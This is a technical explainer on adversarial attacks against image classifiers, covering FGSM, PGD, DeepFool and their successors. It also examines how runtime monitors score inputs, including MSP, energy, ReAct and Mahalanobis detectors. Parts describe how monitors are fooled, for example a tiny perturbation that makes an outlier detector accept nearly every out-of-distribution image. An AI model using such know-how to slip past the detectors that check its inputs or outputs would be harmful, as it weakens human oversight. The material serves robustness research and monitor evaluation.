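The linear approximation predicted a margin of zero after step 1, but the omitted term −5uv added 0.013. At the new point the slope in v has changed sign, so step 2 raises v slightly and crosses the boundary.

DeepFool stops there. PGD was also just past the boundary after its third step, but it continued to (0.20, 0.20), where the margin was −0.24 and the L2 distance from the start was 0.28. If the classifier has only two classes, it starts with 53% confidence in the right class. Its confidence in the wrong class is 56% after PGD, higher than its initial confidence in the right one, and just over 50% after DeepFool.

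FGSM failed on this example at every budget. The L∞ version of DeepFool starts in the same direction but recomputes the slopes after one step. It succeeds in two steps and changes neither value by more than 0.163.

### Why DeepFool can miss the shortest change

The shortest change in the example has a length of 0.114 and leads to about (0.109, 0.032). Before the overshoot, DeepFool's change is 14% longer. Each of its steps takes the shortest way from the current point to the estimated boundary, but the attacker wants the shortest way from the original image. The first step lowered v, and DeepFool did not later check whether raising v from the start would give a shorter total change.

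Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest change that alters the prediction, but they believed its changes were good approximations because they were so small. A DeepFool distance is therefore an upper bound on the minimum. A change of that length is enough to alter the prediction, but a shorter one may exist.

The shortest change ends exactly on the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) used these two properties to test DeepFool.

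DeepFool's changes often overshot the boundary and were not perpendicular to it. The researchers shrank the changes until they stopped working. If each change had ended on the boundary, even a slight reduction would have restored the original prediction. On a CIFAR-10 network, success dropped sharply only when they had shrunk the changes to about 90% of their length. They also measured the cosine of the angle between each change and the perpendicular to the boundary, which should be 1. It averaged 0.89 for LeNet, a small early network, but only 0.14 and 0.21 for two larger modern ones. In the two-variable example it is 0.83.

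DeepFool provably reaches the boundary of a two-class classifier if the gradient never gets too small and changes slowly enough, and if the boundary is close to the starting image. The proof does not cover the angle at which DeepFool reaches the boundary.

### The 2015 comparison with FGSM

To compare classifiers, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defined robustness as the L2 length of the DeepFool change divided by the L2 length of the image, averaged over the test set. The table gives this average as a percentage, next to the same calculation for FGSM and for the optimisation method that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013.

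| Classifier | DeepFool | FGSM | 2013 method | Time per image (DeepFool / FGSM / 2013 method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% | 100% | 25% | 110 ms / 20 ms / over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 11% | 39% | 12% | 50 ms / 10 ms / over 2 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 12% | 2.4% | 1,100 ms / 180 ms / over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 13% | 3.9% | 220 ms / 50 ms / over 7 s |
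| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27% | 3.5% | – | 510 ms / 50 ms / – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% | 4.7% | – | 800 ms / 80 ms / – |

The times come from a 2015 laptop and, for ImageNet, a cheap graphics card from the same period, so only their ratios still matter. DeepFool took about four to ten times as long as FGSM. It was much faster than the 2013 method and found changes at least as small.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, says DeepFool's changes are five times smaller than FGSM's on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ten times smaller on ImageNet. The table's ratios run from 3.5 to 25, and the comparison favoured DeepFool, partly because it measured L2 length, whereas FGSM takes the best step for an L∞ budget. When the researchers compared the L∞ versions on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's changes were only about two to three times smaller.

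FGSM also had to use one ε for all images, while DeepFool found a separate distance for each. The researchers chose the smallest ε at which the classifier got 90% of the images wrong, and this ε was far larger than many of those images needed. On some datasets, as in the two-variable example, FGSM could not make the classifier err on every image even with a very large ε.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs (passes through the training data) on attacked images. Training on DeepFool images raised the measured robustness of the MNIST networks by about 50%, and the Network in Network's test error on ordinary images fell from 11.5% to 11.2%. Training on FGSM images instead raised that error to 21.2%. The researchers suspected that the FGSM changes were too large, and found that training on DeepFool images also helped less when they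 doubled or tripled the changes. However, they measured robustness with DeepFool itself, so the experiment does not show how the retrained networks would do against a stronger attack.

### What later minimum-distance attacks improved

Later attacks find shorter changes, mostly because they keep searching after the first wrong prediction. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) minimises a weighted sum of the length of the change and a penalty based on the logits, and repeats the search with different weights. FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, projects onto linearised boundaries as DeepFool does, but also accounts for the distance to the original image. DDN and its extension to other norms, FMN, repeatedly adjust the allowed length of the change and search again within that limit. ALMA uses the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for constrained optimisation.

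SuperDeepFool makes a smaller modification. It runs DeepFool until the prediction changes, then projects the total change onto the perpendicular to the boundary at that point, which shortens the change and corrects its direction. If this returns the image to its original class, the attack repeats both parts. In the two-variable example, one projection and one more DeepFool step reduce the length of the change from 0.129 to 0.115, close to the minimum of 0.114.

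Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared these attacks on undefended networks. The table gives the median L2 length of the change to the image, for pixel values from 0 to 1, and the number of gradient computations per image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: length | CIFAR-10: gradients | ImageNet: length | ImageNet: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 14 | 0.31 | 23 |
| C&W | 0.12 | 90,000 | 0.21 | 82,667 |
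| DDN | 0.13 | 100 | 0.17 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 900 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 0.10 | 100 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 25 | 0.09 | 37 |

DeepFool needs the fewest gradient computations, but its changes to the image are two to three times longer than those of the best attacks. The gap was larger on a defended MNIST network, where DeepFool succeeded on 93.4% of images with a median change length of 5.31, while the ALMA attack succeeded on all of them with a median of 1.26.

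These figures come from the developers of a competing attack, but an independent comparison also ranks DeepFool low. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and scored how close each came to the smallest changes any of them found. A score of 100% means an attack always matched the smallest known change. Under the L2 norm, averaged over five CIFAR-10 networks, DDN scored 92.9% and DeepFool 40.6%.

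The one-step gradient attack scored 37.9%, almost as much as DeepFool. The testers searched for the smallest successful budget for each image separately, which the 2015 comparison had not done. DeepFool also scored about 1% on one defended network with misleading gradients, which lowered its average. On the undefended network, its lead over the one-step attack was clearer, at 67.2% to 45.5%.

Implementations of DeepFool also differ. On that undefended network, the version in the Foolbox library succeeded on every image, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox succeeded on 78.1% and scored 47.9%. If a study says only that it used DeepFool, readers cannot tell which version was used to test its classifier and monitor.

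### Success rates and confidence

PGD, a fixed-budget attack, gives a success rate at a stated ε, while DeepFool, a minimum-distance attack, gives a distance for each image. A tester can convert distances into a success rate by counting the images whose distance is at most ε. The median distance is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. To get a distance from PGD, a tester can run it with larger and smaller budgets to find the smallest one that succeeds, as Cinà and colleagues did.

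Without such a conversion, the success rates are not comparable. DeepFool's success rate approaches 100% on undefended networks largely because nothing limits the size of its changes. These changes are still usually small. Their median L2 length of 0.26 on CIFAR-10 is less than a sixth of the 1.74 that an FGSM change can reach at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

Some studies limit the size of DeepFool's perturbations. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that, at L2 limits of 0.798 and 1.596, DeepFool's success rates on CIFAR-10 networks were above 99.7% without the paper's proposed defence and below 2.3% with it. The defence reduces the gradients to zero, which is gradient masking, so the low rates are weak evidence that the networks became harder to fool.

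FGSM's success rate varies most. In *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019), it was 89% on an MNIST network and 97% and 92% on two ImageNet networks, Inception v3 and a ResNet. Kurakin and colleagues found a rate of about half on Inception v3, so the rate clearly depends on the set-up. In the same 2019 paper, an L2 version of PGD succeeded on practically every image with changes that were, on average, less than half as large in L2 norm as FGSM's.

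Cinà and colleagues explain that an attacker has to trade off a small change to the image against a confident error. PGD uses its whole budget to raise the loss, which tends to increase confidence in a wrong class. DeepFool stops near a tie between two classes, and at an exact tie neither class can have more than 50% confidence.

The overshoot adds little confidence in the wrong class. If the margin falls linearly, a 2% overshoot brings it to −2% of its original value. With two classes and an original margin of 10, the confidence goes from over 99.99% in the right class to 55% in the wrong one. The final confidence is higher when DeepFool's last step goes well past the boundary. If the boundary lies 90% of the way along the total change to the image, the same calculation gives 75%.

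*Feature Squeezing* (2017) reports the same tendency in tests of eleven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. FGSM and DeepFool often produced errors with low confidence, while most of the other attacks produced them with high confidence. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 92% on ordinary images, so an error with confidence near 50% stands out. However, Goodfellow and colleagues' results for maxout networks showed that FGSM's errors do not always have low confidence.

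The table compares the three attacks in their usual forms. The success rates are for undefended networks.

| | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Raise the loss as much as possible within ε, using one linear approximation | Raise the loss as much as possible within ε | Find the smallest change that alters the predicted class |
| Usual norm | L∞ | L∞, sometimes L2 | L2, sometimes L∞ |
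| Steps | One | A fixed number, often 7 to 100 | Until the class changes, usually fewer than four |
| Parameters | ε | ε, step size, number of steps, number of random starts | Overshoot, maximum number of steps, number of classes to check |
| Typical success rate | From about half to 97%, depending on network and budget | Close to 100% | Close to 100%, with no limit on size |
| Confidence of the error | Varies, often low | Usually high | Usually low, often not far above 50% |

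## Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions are different targets

Anyone who tests a monitor on attacked images has to decide whether it should reject all of them, because they have been altered, or only those the classifier gets wrong. These are nearly the same images for PGD on an undefended classifier, where almost every attacked image causes an error. FGSM can fail on about half of its images, so the choice matters much more for that attack.

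### The two definitions

Guérin and colleagues defined both targets formally. Let Ω(x) be the true class of an image x, and f(x) the class that the classifier predicts. The model scope of f is the set of images it classifies correctly:

D(f) = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

Out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection means accepting every image inside a classifier's scope, D(f), and rejecting every image outside it. This scope is specific to one classifier. If engineers retrain the network, it will probably make different errors, so a perfect OMS monitor would have to reject different images.

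Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses a different set, D(ID), which contains all images from the same distribution as the training data. A perfect OOD monitor accepts every image in D(ID) and rejects the rest. This definition doesn't involve the classifier f, so whether the monitor should accept an image depends only on the task and the training data.

Testers can score the same monitor against either target. A monitor that rejects images with low softmax confidence, for example, works the same way whether testers count unfamiliar images or wrong predictions. Guérin and colleagues therefore describe OOD and OMS as ways to evaluate a monitor, not as two kinds of monitor.

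Later papers use the terms OOD and out-of-model-scope (OMS) differently. Dario and colleagues, a group that includes Guérin, sort monitors by the data they use. An OOD monitor uses only the classifier's input, while an OMS monitor uses its inner layers or its output. They reason that an anomaly in those layers may come from a strange image or from the classifier processing an ordinary one incorrectly. Many detectors published as OOD detectors are OMS monitors in this scheme. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input out-of-model-scope when the network's internal representation lacks the features that its output stage relies on. That criterion does not include whether the prediction is correct. In tests on attacked images, OMS usually has its original meaning, a wrong prediction.

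### Familiar or unfamiliar, right or wrong

An image can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the classifier can be right or wrong about it. The table gives an example of each combination for a CIFAR-10 classifier, based on cases that Guérin and colleagues discuss.

| | Classifier is right | Classifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar image** | An ordinary photograph of a cat, classified as a cat | An ordinary photograph of a frog, classified as something else |
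| **Unfamiliar image** | The cat photograph with its brightness greatly increased, still classified as a cat | A picture of a dinosaur, which belongs to none of the ten classes |

A perfect OOD monitor and a perfect OMS monitor both accept the ordinary cat and reject the dinosaur. The OOD monitor also accepts the frog and rejects the bright cat, while the OMS monitor does the opposite.

The frog is the dangerous case, because even a perfect OOD monitor lets the error through. With the bright cat, the system rejects a correct prediction, which reduces availability.

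A successful attack always belongs in the right-hand column of the table, and a failed one in the left. A tester can determine the column just by comparing the prediction with the true class. Researchers disagree about the row, which depends on whether an attacked photograph of a cat is still a familiar image.

### Is an attacked image out-of-distribution?

Guérin and colleagues treat attacked images as one of three kinds of OOD data in their tests: new classes, covariate shift and adversarial attacks. Covariate shift is a change in how images look that leaves their true class the same, such as rain or a faulty sensor. They describe an adversarial input as one that someone modified to make the network fail with high confidence, and distinguish it from covariate shift by its malicious intent and imperceptible changes. Requiring high confidence would exclude many DeepFool images, because DeepFool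 usually stops near a tie between two classes. Guérin and colleagues also admit that the boundary of the category is unclear, and ask whether changing random pixels counts as an attack if it causes a few extra errors.

*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) gives a reason to count attacked images as OOD. They often differ significantly from the classifier's training data, although the shift is artificial and usually aimed at one model. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also lists adversarial perturbations as a form of covariate shift and includes them among OOD inputs.

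This reasoning is more convincing for a collection of images than for a single image. A thousand FGSM images come from a different process than a thousand untouched photographs, so the two sets have different distributions. But changing each pixel in one photograph by one or two brightness levels may produce a picture that a camera could also have taken, and then nothing in the picture itself makes it unlike the training data.

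Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, take the opposite view. They consider only changes small enough to preserve an image's meaning, and they assume, by definition, that such changes don't move it into or out of the distribution. A slightly altered photograph of a cat is therefore still in-distribution, and a slightly altered picture of a dinosaur is still OOD. Without a limit on the size of the change, this definition would also make the very bright cat in-distribution. Chen and colleagues avoid this by allowing only small L∞ perturbations.

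Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) try to combine the two views in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*. They class attacks on the classifier as covariate shift that preserves meaning, and describe the results as altered in-distribution images, not images from a completely different distribution. They adopt Chen and colleagues' rule and also require a change in the classifier's attention map, which highlights the regions of an image that contributed most to the prediction.

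The extra condition only partly fits Lorenz and colleagues' own measurements. DeepFool succeeded on every image, but for many of them the attention map hardly changed. The condition also makes the definition depend on the classifier again, when it was supposed to be about data. Lorenz and colleagues call attacked images versions of familiar ones, but they still score detectors on how well they flag attacked images, as one would for OOD images.

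This stems from an older disagreement about covariate shift in general. Many researchers think a monitor should not reject a picture of a cat merely because of fog, since a classifier ought to recognise the cat anyway. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that treating such images as OOD contradicts the goal of a classifier that generalises beyond its training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues' survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists adversarial examples under covariate shift and says that researchers mostly study such shifts as a matter of robustness, while mainstream OOD detection looks for new classes. On that view, researchers should address attacks by improving the classifier.

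But some shifts do ruin an image. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes a continuum from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, and acknowledges that there is no universal definition of where a monitor should start rejecting images. According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), some studies count all covariate-shifted images as in-distribution and others count them all as OOD, while Averly and Chao proposed a criterion based on the model's own predictions. Their criterion is close to OMS detection.

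Guérin's own classification has also changed. Dario and colleagues' 2026 paper lists adversarial attacks as a known source of in-distribution errors. An attacked frog image would therefore move from the bottom row of the table under the 2022 classification to the top row under the 2026 one.

### How often detectors flag PGD images

Chen and colleagues also supported their view with an experiment. They attacked CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers using ten steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255, targeting only the classifier, and counted how many attacked images various OOD detectors flagged. Each detector's threshold accepted 95% of the original test images.

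The first three detectors use an ordinary classifier. MSP (maximum softmax probability) flags images on which the highest softmax confidence is low. ODIN applies the same idea after rescaling the logits and slightly altering the image, and the Mahalanobis detector measures how far the network's inner activity is from that of the training classes. The other rows use classifiers with special training:

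- OE (outlier exposure) adds a large set of unrelated images, on which the network learns to be unsure.
- ADV is Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training.
- AOE combines adversarial training with outlier exposure.
- ALOE, Chen and colleagues' own method, attacks the unrelated images during training as well.

The table also gives each classifier's accuracy on the attacked images, which Chen and colleagues measured separately at the same budget and number of steps.

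| Detector | CIFAR-10: flagged | CIFAR-10: still classified correctly | CIFAR-100: flagged | CIFAR-100: still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 10.75% | 25.38% | 0.06% | 7.29% |
| ODIN | 4.02% | 25.38% | 0.74% | 7.29% |
| Mahalanobis | 7.13% | 25.38% | 4.29% | 7.29% |
| OE | 12.22% | 28.94% | 4.36% | 7.84% |
| OE + ODIN | 12.95% | 28.94% | 5.21% | 7.84% |
| ADV | 7.69% | 84.81% | 3.14% | 54.58% |
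| AOE | 11.18% | 78.60% | 8.08% | 52.96% |
| ALOE | 8.85% | 84.02% | 7.32% | 55.97% |
| ALOE + ODIN | 8.71% | 84.02% | 7.06% | 55.97% |

No detector flagged more than 13% of the attacked images. Chen and colleagues concluded that such images are closer to in-distribution than to OOD. On CIFAR-10, the OE detector flagged about 95.5% of images of new classes, drawn from six unrelated datasets, but only 12.22% of the attacked ones, which supports their conclusion to some extent.

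The flag rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because a detector can miss an unfamiliar image. With a threshold that accepts 95% of original images, a detector should flag about 5% of any new images from the same distribution. MSP flagged only 0.06% of attacked CIFAR-100 images. It scored them as more normal than the real ones, presumably because PGD had raised the classifier's confidence in a wrong class.

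In the same paper, Chen and colleagues also attacked the OE detector itself on CIFAR-10, altering both familiar and unrelated images by at most 1/255. The share of unrelated images it accepted rose from 4.47% to 99.99%, although those images were still OOD by the paper's own rule. If a detector can accept nearly every OOD image after such a small change, its acceptance of a PGD image is weak evidence that the image is in-distribution.

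*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a more general version of this objection. Detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty measure how uncertain its choice between known classes is, while those based on its internal features measure how far those features are from the ones seen in training. Neither method measures whether the image comes from another distribution.

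The table is easier to interpret as a test of error detection, at least for the ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, they misclassified 74.62% of the attacked images. MSP flagged 10.75% of the attacked images, so even if every flagged image was an error, it caught at most 14% of the errors (10.75/74.62). The same calculation gives at most 18% for OE with ODIN, the highest rate in the table. On CIFAR-100, it gives less than 0.1% for MSP and less than 6% for OE with ODIN.

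The calculation gives much looser bounds for ALOE. Its classifier got only 15.98% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images wrong, so a monitor meant to catch wrong predictions should have accepted most of the images. The detector flagged 8.85% of them and, depending on which ones, could have caught anywhere from none to 55% of the errors.

### An attack that fails

A classifier may still answer "cat" after FGSM alters a photograph of a cat. In tests by Lorenz and colleagues on a CIFAR-10 network, FGSM at 8/255 succeeded 59.21% of the time, so about four in ten attempts failed. The success rate was 99.88% for PGD and 100% for DeepFool.

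The table shows what a perfect monitor would do with the image under each definition, and what it would do if the attack had succeeded.

| Definition | Failed attack | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| OOD, with attacked images counted as OOD (Guérin and colleagues) | Reject | Reject |
| OOD, with slightly altered images counted as in-distribution (Chen and colleagues) | Accept | Accept |
| OMS | Accept | Reject |

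Each OOD definition gives the answer a safety engineer would want only when the classifier is right or only when it is wrong. If testers count every attacked image as OOD, they credit a monitor for rejecting an image that the classifier correctly labels "cat". If they count slightly altered images as in-distribution, they credit a monitor for accepting a cat image that the classifier labels "truck".

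Under Lorenz and colleagues' definition, whether the failed attack produced an adversarial input depends on the classifier's attention map. If the attention moved to a different part of the photograph, their condition holds, even though the prediction was still correct. If it did not move, the condition fails, and the image is apparently not an adversarial input, although someone deliberately altered it.

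It can be reasonable to reject a failed attack, because it suggests that somebody is tampering with the camera feed and the next attempt may succeed. But detecting an attacker is then a third target for the monitor, and the tester would have to score it separately from detecting unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions.

### Is OOD detection only a proxy?

Researchers developed OOD detection mostly for safety, believing that a network is reliable on data like its training data and unreliable elsewhere. Guérin and colleagues argue that OOD detection is only a proxy for finding errors, and an easier task. Their argument has four premises.

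1. A runtime monitor exists to stop wrong predictions before they affect the rest of the system.
2. Familiar images can cause errors, and unfamiliar ones can get correct predictions.
3. The boundary of the training distribution is unclear, whereas a prediction is either right or wrong.
4. Testers have labelled images and can run the classifier on them, so they can measure directly how many errors a monitor catches.

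They conclude that testers should score monitors on errors, since nobody needs a proxy for something that they can easily measure.

The second premise is the easiest to check, because classifiers make errors even on their training data. A ResNet-34 network in the study misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images on which it had trained. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) makes the same point about training sets in general, and uses OMS in its tests. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven detectors on images of new classes and on corrupted images of known classes that the classifier still got right. None could reject a large share of the new-class images without also rejecting many of the correctly classified corrupted ones.

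For the third premise, Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images. The ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. It is hard to say at which factor the images became OOD, because at a factor of 2 the network had lost 13 percentage points of accuracy but still classified four out of five images correctly. They also cite work by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun showing that images are so high-dimensional that even ordinary test images almost never lie between the training images, so strictly speaking, only the training images are in-distribution beyond doubt.

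Guérin and colleagues considered two ways to remove the ambiguity. The first is to have people label images as OOD, but the images people find odd are not necessarily the ones a network tends to misclassify. The second is to call a set of images OOD when the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a fixed level, but this definition applies to sets, and a monitor has to judge one image at a time.

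Whether a prediction is correct can also be ambiguous. At a brightness factor of 4, one of the dog photographs is so washed out that Guérin and colleagues wonder whether it should still count as a dog, which makes it unclear whether the prediction is right. Small adversarial changes largely avoid this problem because a person can still see what the image shows. The third premise is therefore stronger for attacked images than for heavily corrupted ones.

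The first premise leaves out applications where detecting unfamiliar inputs is a goal in itself. Yang and colleagues mention medical image classification, where designers may want a system to refuse any image that departs from its training data, even if its answer would have been correct. A correct answer on an unfamiliar image may be luck, and a hospital may not want to depend on it.

The best argument for detecting unfamiliar inputs is that a monitor on a flying drone has no true labels, so it cannot check whether a prediction is correct. Dario and colleagues call the model scope purely theoretical for this reason, since finding it would require the true class of every possible input. A monitor has to rely on a sign of error that it can observe, and unfamiliarity is a natural choice. When the input belongs to a new class, the prediction is certain to be wrong. A classifier trained on ten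 other classes cannot label a dinosaur correctly, so a monitor that detects the dinosaur has also detected an error.

This reply justifies using unfamiliarity as a signal for the monitor, but not scoring monitors on it. Testers have the labels that the drone lacks, and so do the engineers who fit the monitor. Guérin and colleagues used such labels to fit Outside-the-Box, a monitor that draws boxes around the inner-layer values of the training images and rejects anything outside them. When they left out the training images that the classifier got wrong, the boxes became tighter. Average recall on errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, and average precision stayed at 0.68 to two decimals. The gain is small, but the change takes almost no effort and makes sense only if errors are the target.

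Unfamiliar inputs still matter when a monitor is scored on errors, because a test set of ordinary photographs contains only the errors a classifier makes on ordinary photographs. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend including new classes, corrupted images and attacked images in OMS tests, and note that OMS studies rarely do so.

### A perfect OOD detector still misses errors

How good would the proxy be if OOD detection were a solved problem? Guérin and colleagues simulated this case. They used three datasets as the familiar data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They paired each with nine sets of OOD images:

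- three sets of new classes, taken from other datasets
- three covariate shifts, in which they brightened, blurred or pixelated the test images
- three attacks, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, with the default settings of a software library called Torchattacks.

That makes 27 OOD datasets and, with a DenseNet and a ResNet for each, 54 scenarios. The perfect detector needed no training because the researchers knew where each image came from. It rejected every image from the OOD set and accepted every image from the original test set. The researchers then calculated its recall and precision for errors.

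In most of the 18 scenarios with new classes, the perfect OOD detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors (median recall was below 0.93). Recall was even lower for covariate shifts and attacks. Precision was always 1 for new classes, where every prediction is wrong, but was considerably lower for the other two.

Simple arithmetic accounts for this pattern. Take equal numbers of original and attacked images, and suppose that the classifier gets 7% of the originals wrong. Let s be the share of attacked images that it gets wrong. The perfect detector rejects all attacked images, so it catches every error among them and none among the originals. For errors,

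recall = s / (s + 0.07) and precision = s.

| Attacked images that the classifier gets wrong (s) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.93 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.2 |

The first row resembles a strong attack, such as PGD, on an undefended network. It also applies to inputs from new classes, which the classifier always gets wrong. The second row is close to the FGSM result of Lorenz and colleagues on CIFAR-10. The third might result from a weak attack or a well-defended network.

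The share of a classifier's errors that an OOD detector can catch depends on both the attack and the classifier's ordinary error rate. Chen and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-100 network got 24.74% of the original images wrong. Even if an attack succeeded on every image, a perfect OOD detector would flag only the attacked copies, so it would catch 1/(1 + 0.2474), or 80%, of the network's errors on the originals and copies combined.

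Low recall in this calculation does not always mean more danger. Chen and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified 5.92% of original images and 74.62% of PGD images, while the one they trained with ALOE misclassified 6.11% and 15.98%, respectively. The comparison below assumes 10,000 images of each kind.

| | Ordinary classifier | ALOE classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in total | 8,054 | 2,209 |
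| Errors that a perfect OOD detector misses | 592 | 611 |
| Recall | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Correct predictions that it rejects | 2,538 | 8,402 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.16 |

The detector misses almost the same number of errors in both cases. Recall falls because the ALOE classifier makes far fewer errors on attacked images, so the missed errors are a larger share of all errors. The more serious problem is that the detector rejects more than three times as many correct predictions. A better classifier makes the perfect OOD detector less useful because the classifier now gets most of the rejected inputs right.

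The recall figures also depend on equal numbers of original and attacked images. If there were 100 originals for each attacked image, and every attack succeeded, the perfect detector would catch 1 error for every 7 it missed. Its recall would be 12.5%, although its OOD detection would still be perfect.

All of this assumes that attacked images are OOD. If they are in-distribution, as Chen and colleagues hold, a perfect OOD detector accepts them along with the originals and catches no errors. Recall for the same classifier, images and errors can therefore be 0.93 or zero, depending only on whether the tester labels the attacked images as OOD.

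The simulation shows how much detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting wrong predictions, but it does not predict how well a real monitor will perform. A real monitor may catch some errors on ordinary photographs, for instance because the classifier's confidence was low, and it may miss many attacked images. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors and found different results for errors than for OOD images.

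## How monitors score an input, and what each attack does to the score

Of the six monitors that Guérin and colleagues compared, four use the classifier's logits. The other two use the image's features, which are the values produced by the last layer before the logits, called the penultimate layer. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant.

Each of these monitors measures a property that its designers expect abnormal images in general to have, so it can detect an attacked image only if the attack gives the image that property.

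### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence in the class it predicts:

MSP(x) = max over i of p(i).

The monitor rejects an image if this value is below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* to detect both wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs, assuming that a classifier tends to be less confident in either case.

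The monitor can work with inaccurate confidences as long as they rank images in the right order. On CIFAR-10, the wrong predictions of Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier had an average confidence of 80%, but correct predictions usually had a higher confidence, so MSP still separated the two with an AUROC of 93%. An MNIST classifier had an average confidence of 91% on images of random noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute these high confidences to the exponential in the softmax function, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in confidence.

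### Energy

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give the same confidence as logits of 14, 12 and 11. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also depends on their overall level:

E(x) = −log[exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(k))].

The monitor rejects images with high energy. It is easier to work with −E, which is higher for more normal images. It equals 4.17 for the first set of logits above and 14.17 for the second. The largest logit dominates the sum, and the exact relation is

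−E(x) = largest logit − log MSP(x).

Liu and colleagues argue that training with the cross-entropy loss lowers the energy of the training images, mainly by raising the logit of the true class, so unfamiliar images should have higher energy. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 classifier assigned a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to a house number from SVHN, but −E was 11.19 for the photograph and 7.11 for the house number. Over six sets of unfamiliar images, replacing MSP with energy reduced the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, although energy had a lower AUROC than MSP on two of them.

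*TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes get larger logits than others even on normal images, so the energy partly depends on the image's class. To correct for this, *TriScore* subtracts each class's average logit on normal images before computing the energy.

### ReAct

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, found that unfamiliar images often produce a few very large feature values, which inflate the logits. ReAct caps every feature value hᵢ at a constant c,

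h̄ᵢ = min(hᵢ, c),

and recomputes the logits from the capped features. The monitor then applies MSP or energy to the new logits. The researchers set c so that 90% of the feature values on normal images fall below it.

Suppose a logit uses three features with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and the cap c is 1. An ordinary image with features of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has a logit of 5.2, which the cap does not change. An unfamiliar image with features of 0.2, 0.3 and 4 has a logit of 12.8, which the cap reduces to 3.8. The cap therefore makes the unfamiliar image look less normal than the ordinary one, instead of more normal.

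On an ImageNet classifier, ReAct reduced the average FPR95 of the energy score from 58.4% to 31.4%. The reduction on CIFAR-10 was much smaller, from 35.6% to 32.9%. Capping also reduced the ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid this loss by using the capped logits only for the monitor and the original logits for the prediction.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compare an image's features with those of the training images:

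1. Run the training images through the network and record their features.
2. Average the features of each class c to get a class mean, μ(c).
3. Compute a single covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how features vary around their class means.
4. For a new image with features h, compute (h − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ(c)) for every class, and keep the smallest result.

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, and the monitor rejects images when it is large. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary little.

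The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, that all these distributions have the same covariance, and that abnormal images lie far from all of them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) rejected the first assumption with a statistical test. On their CIFAR-10 network, the monitor's FPR95 ranged from 6.0% on one unfamiliar dataset to 83.5% on another.

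Lee and colleagues also combined scores from several layers and changed each image slightly before scoring it, in the direction that makes it look more normal. This change is an FGSM step on the monitor's own score, and it works because it can affect normal images differently from abnormal ones. On a CIFAR-10 network, with 95% of normal images accepted, the basic score flagged 54.5% of SVHN images and the score with both refinements flagged 96.4%. Guérin and colleagues used only the last layer before the logits, so their results may understate what the full method can do.

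### Nearest-neighbour distance

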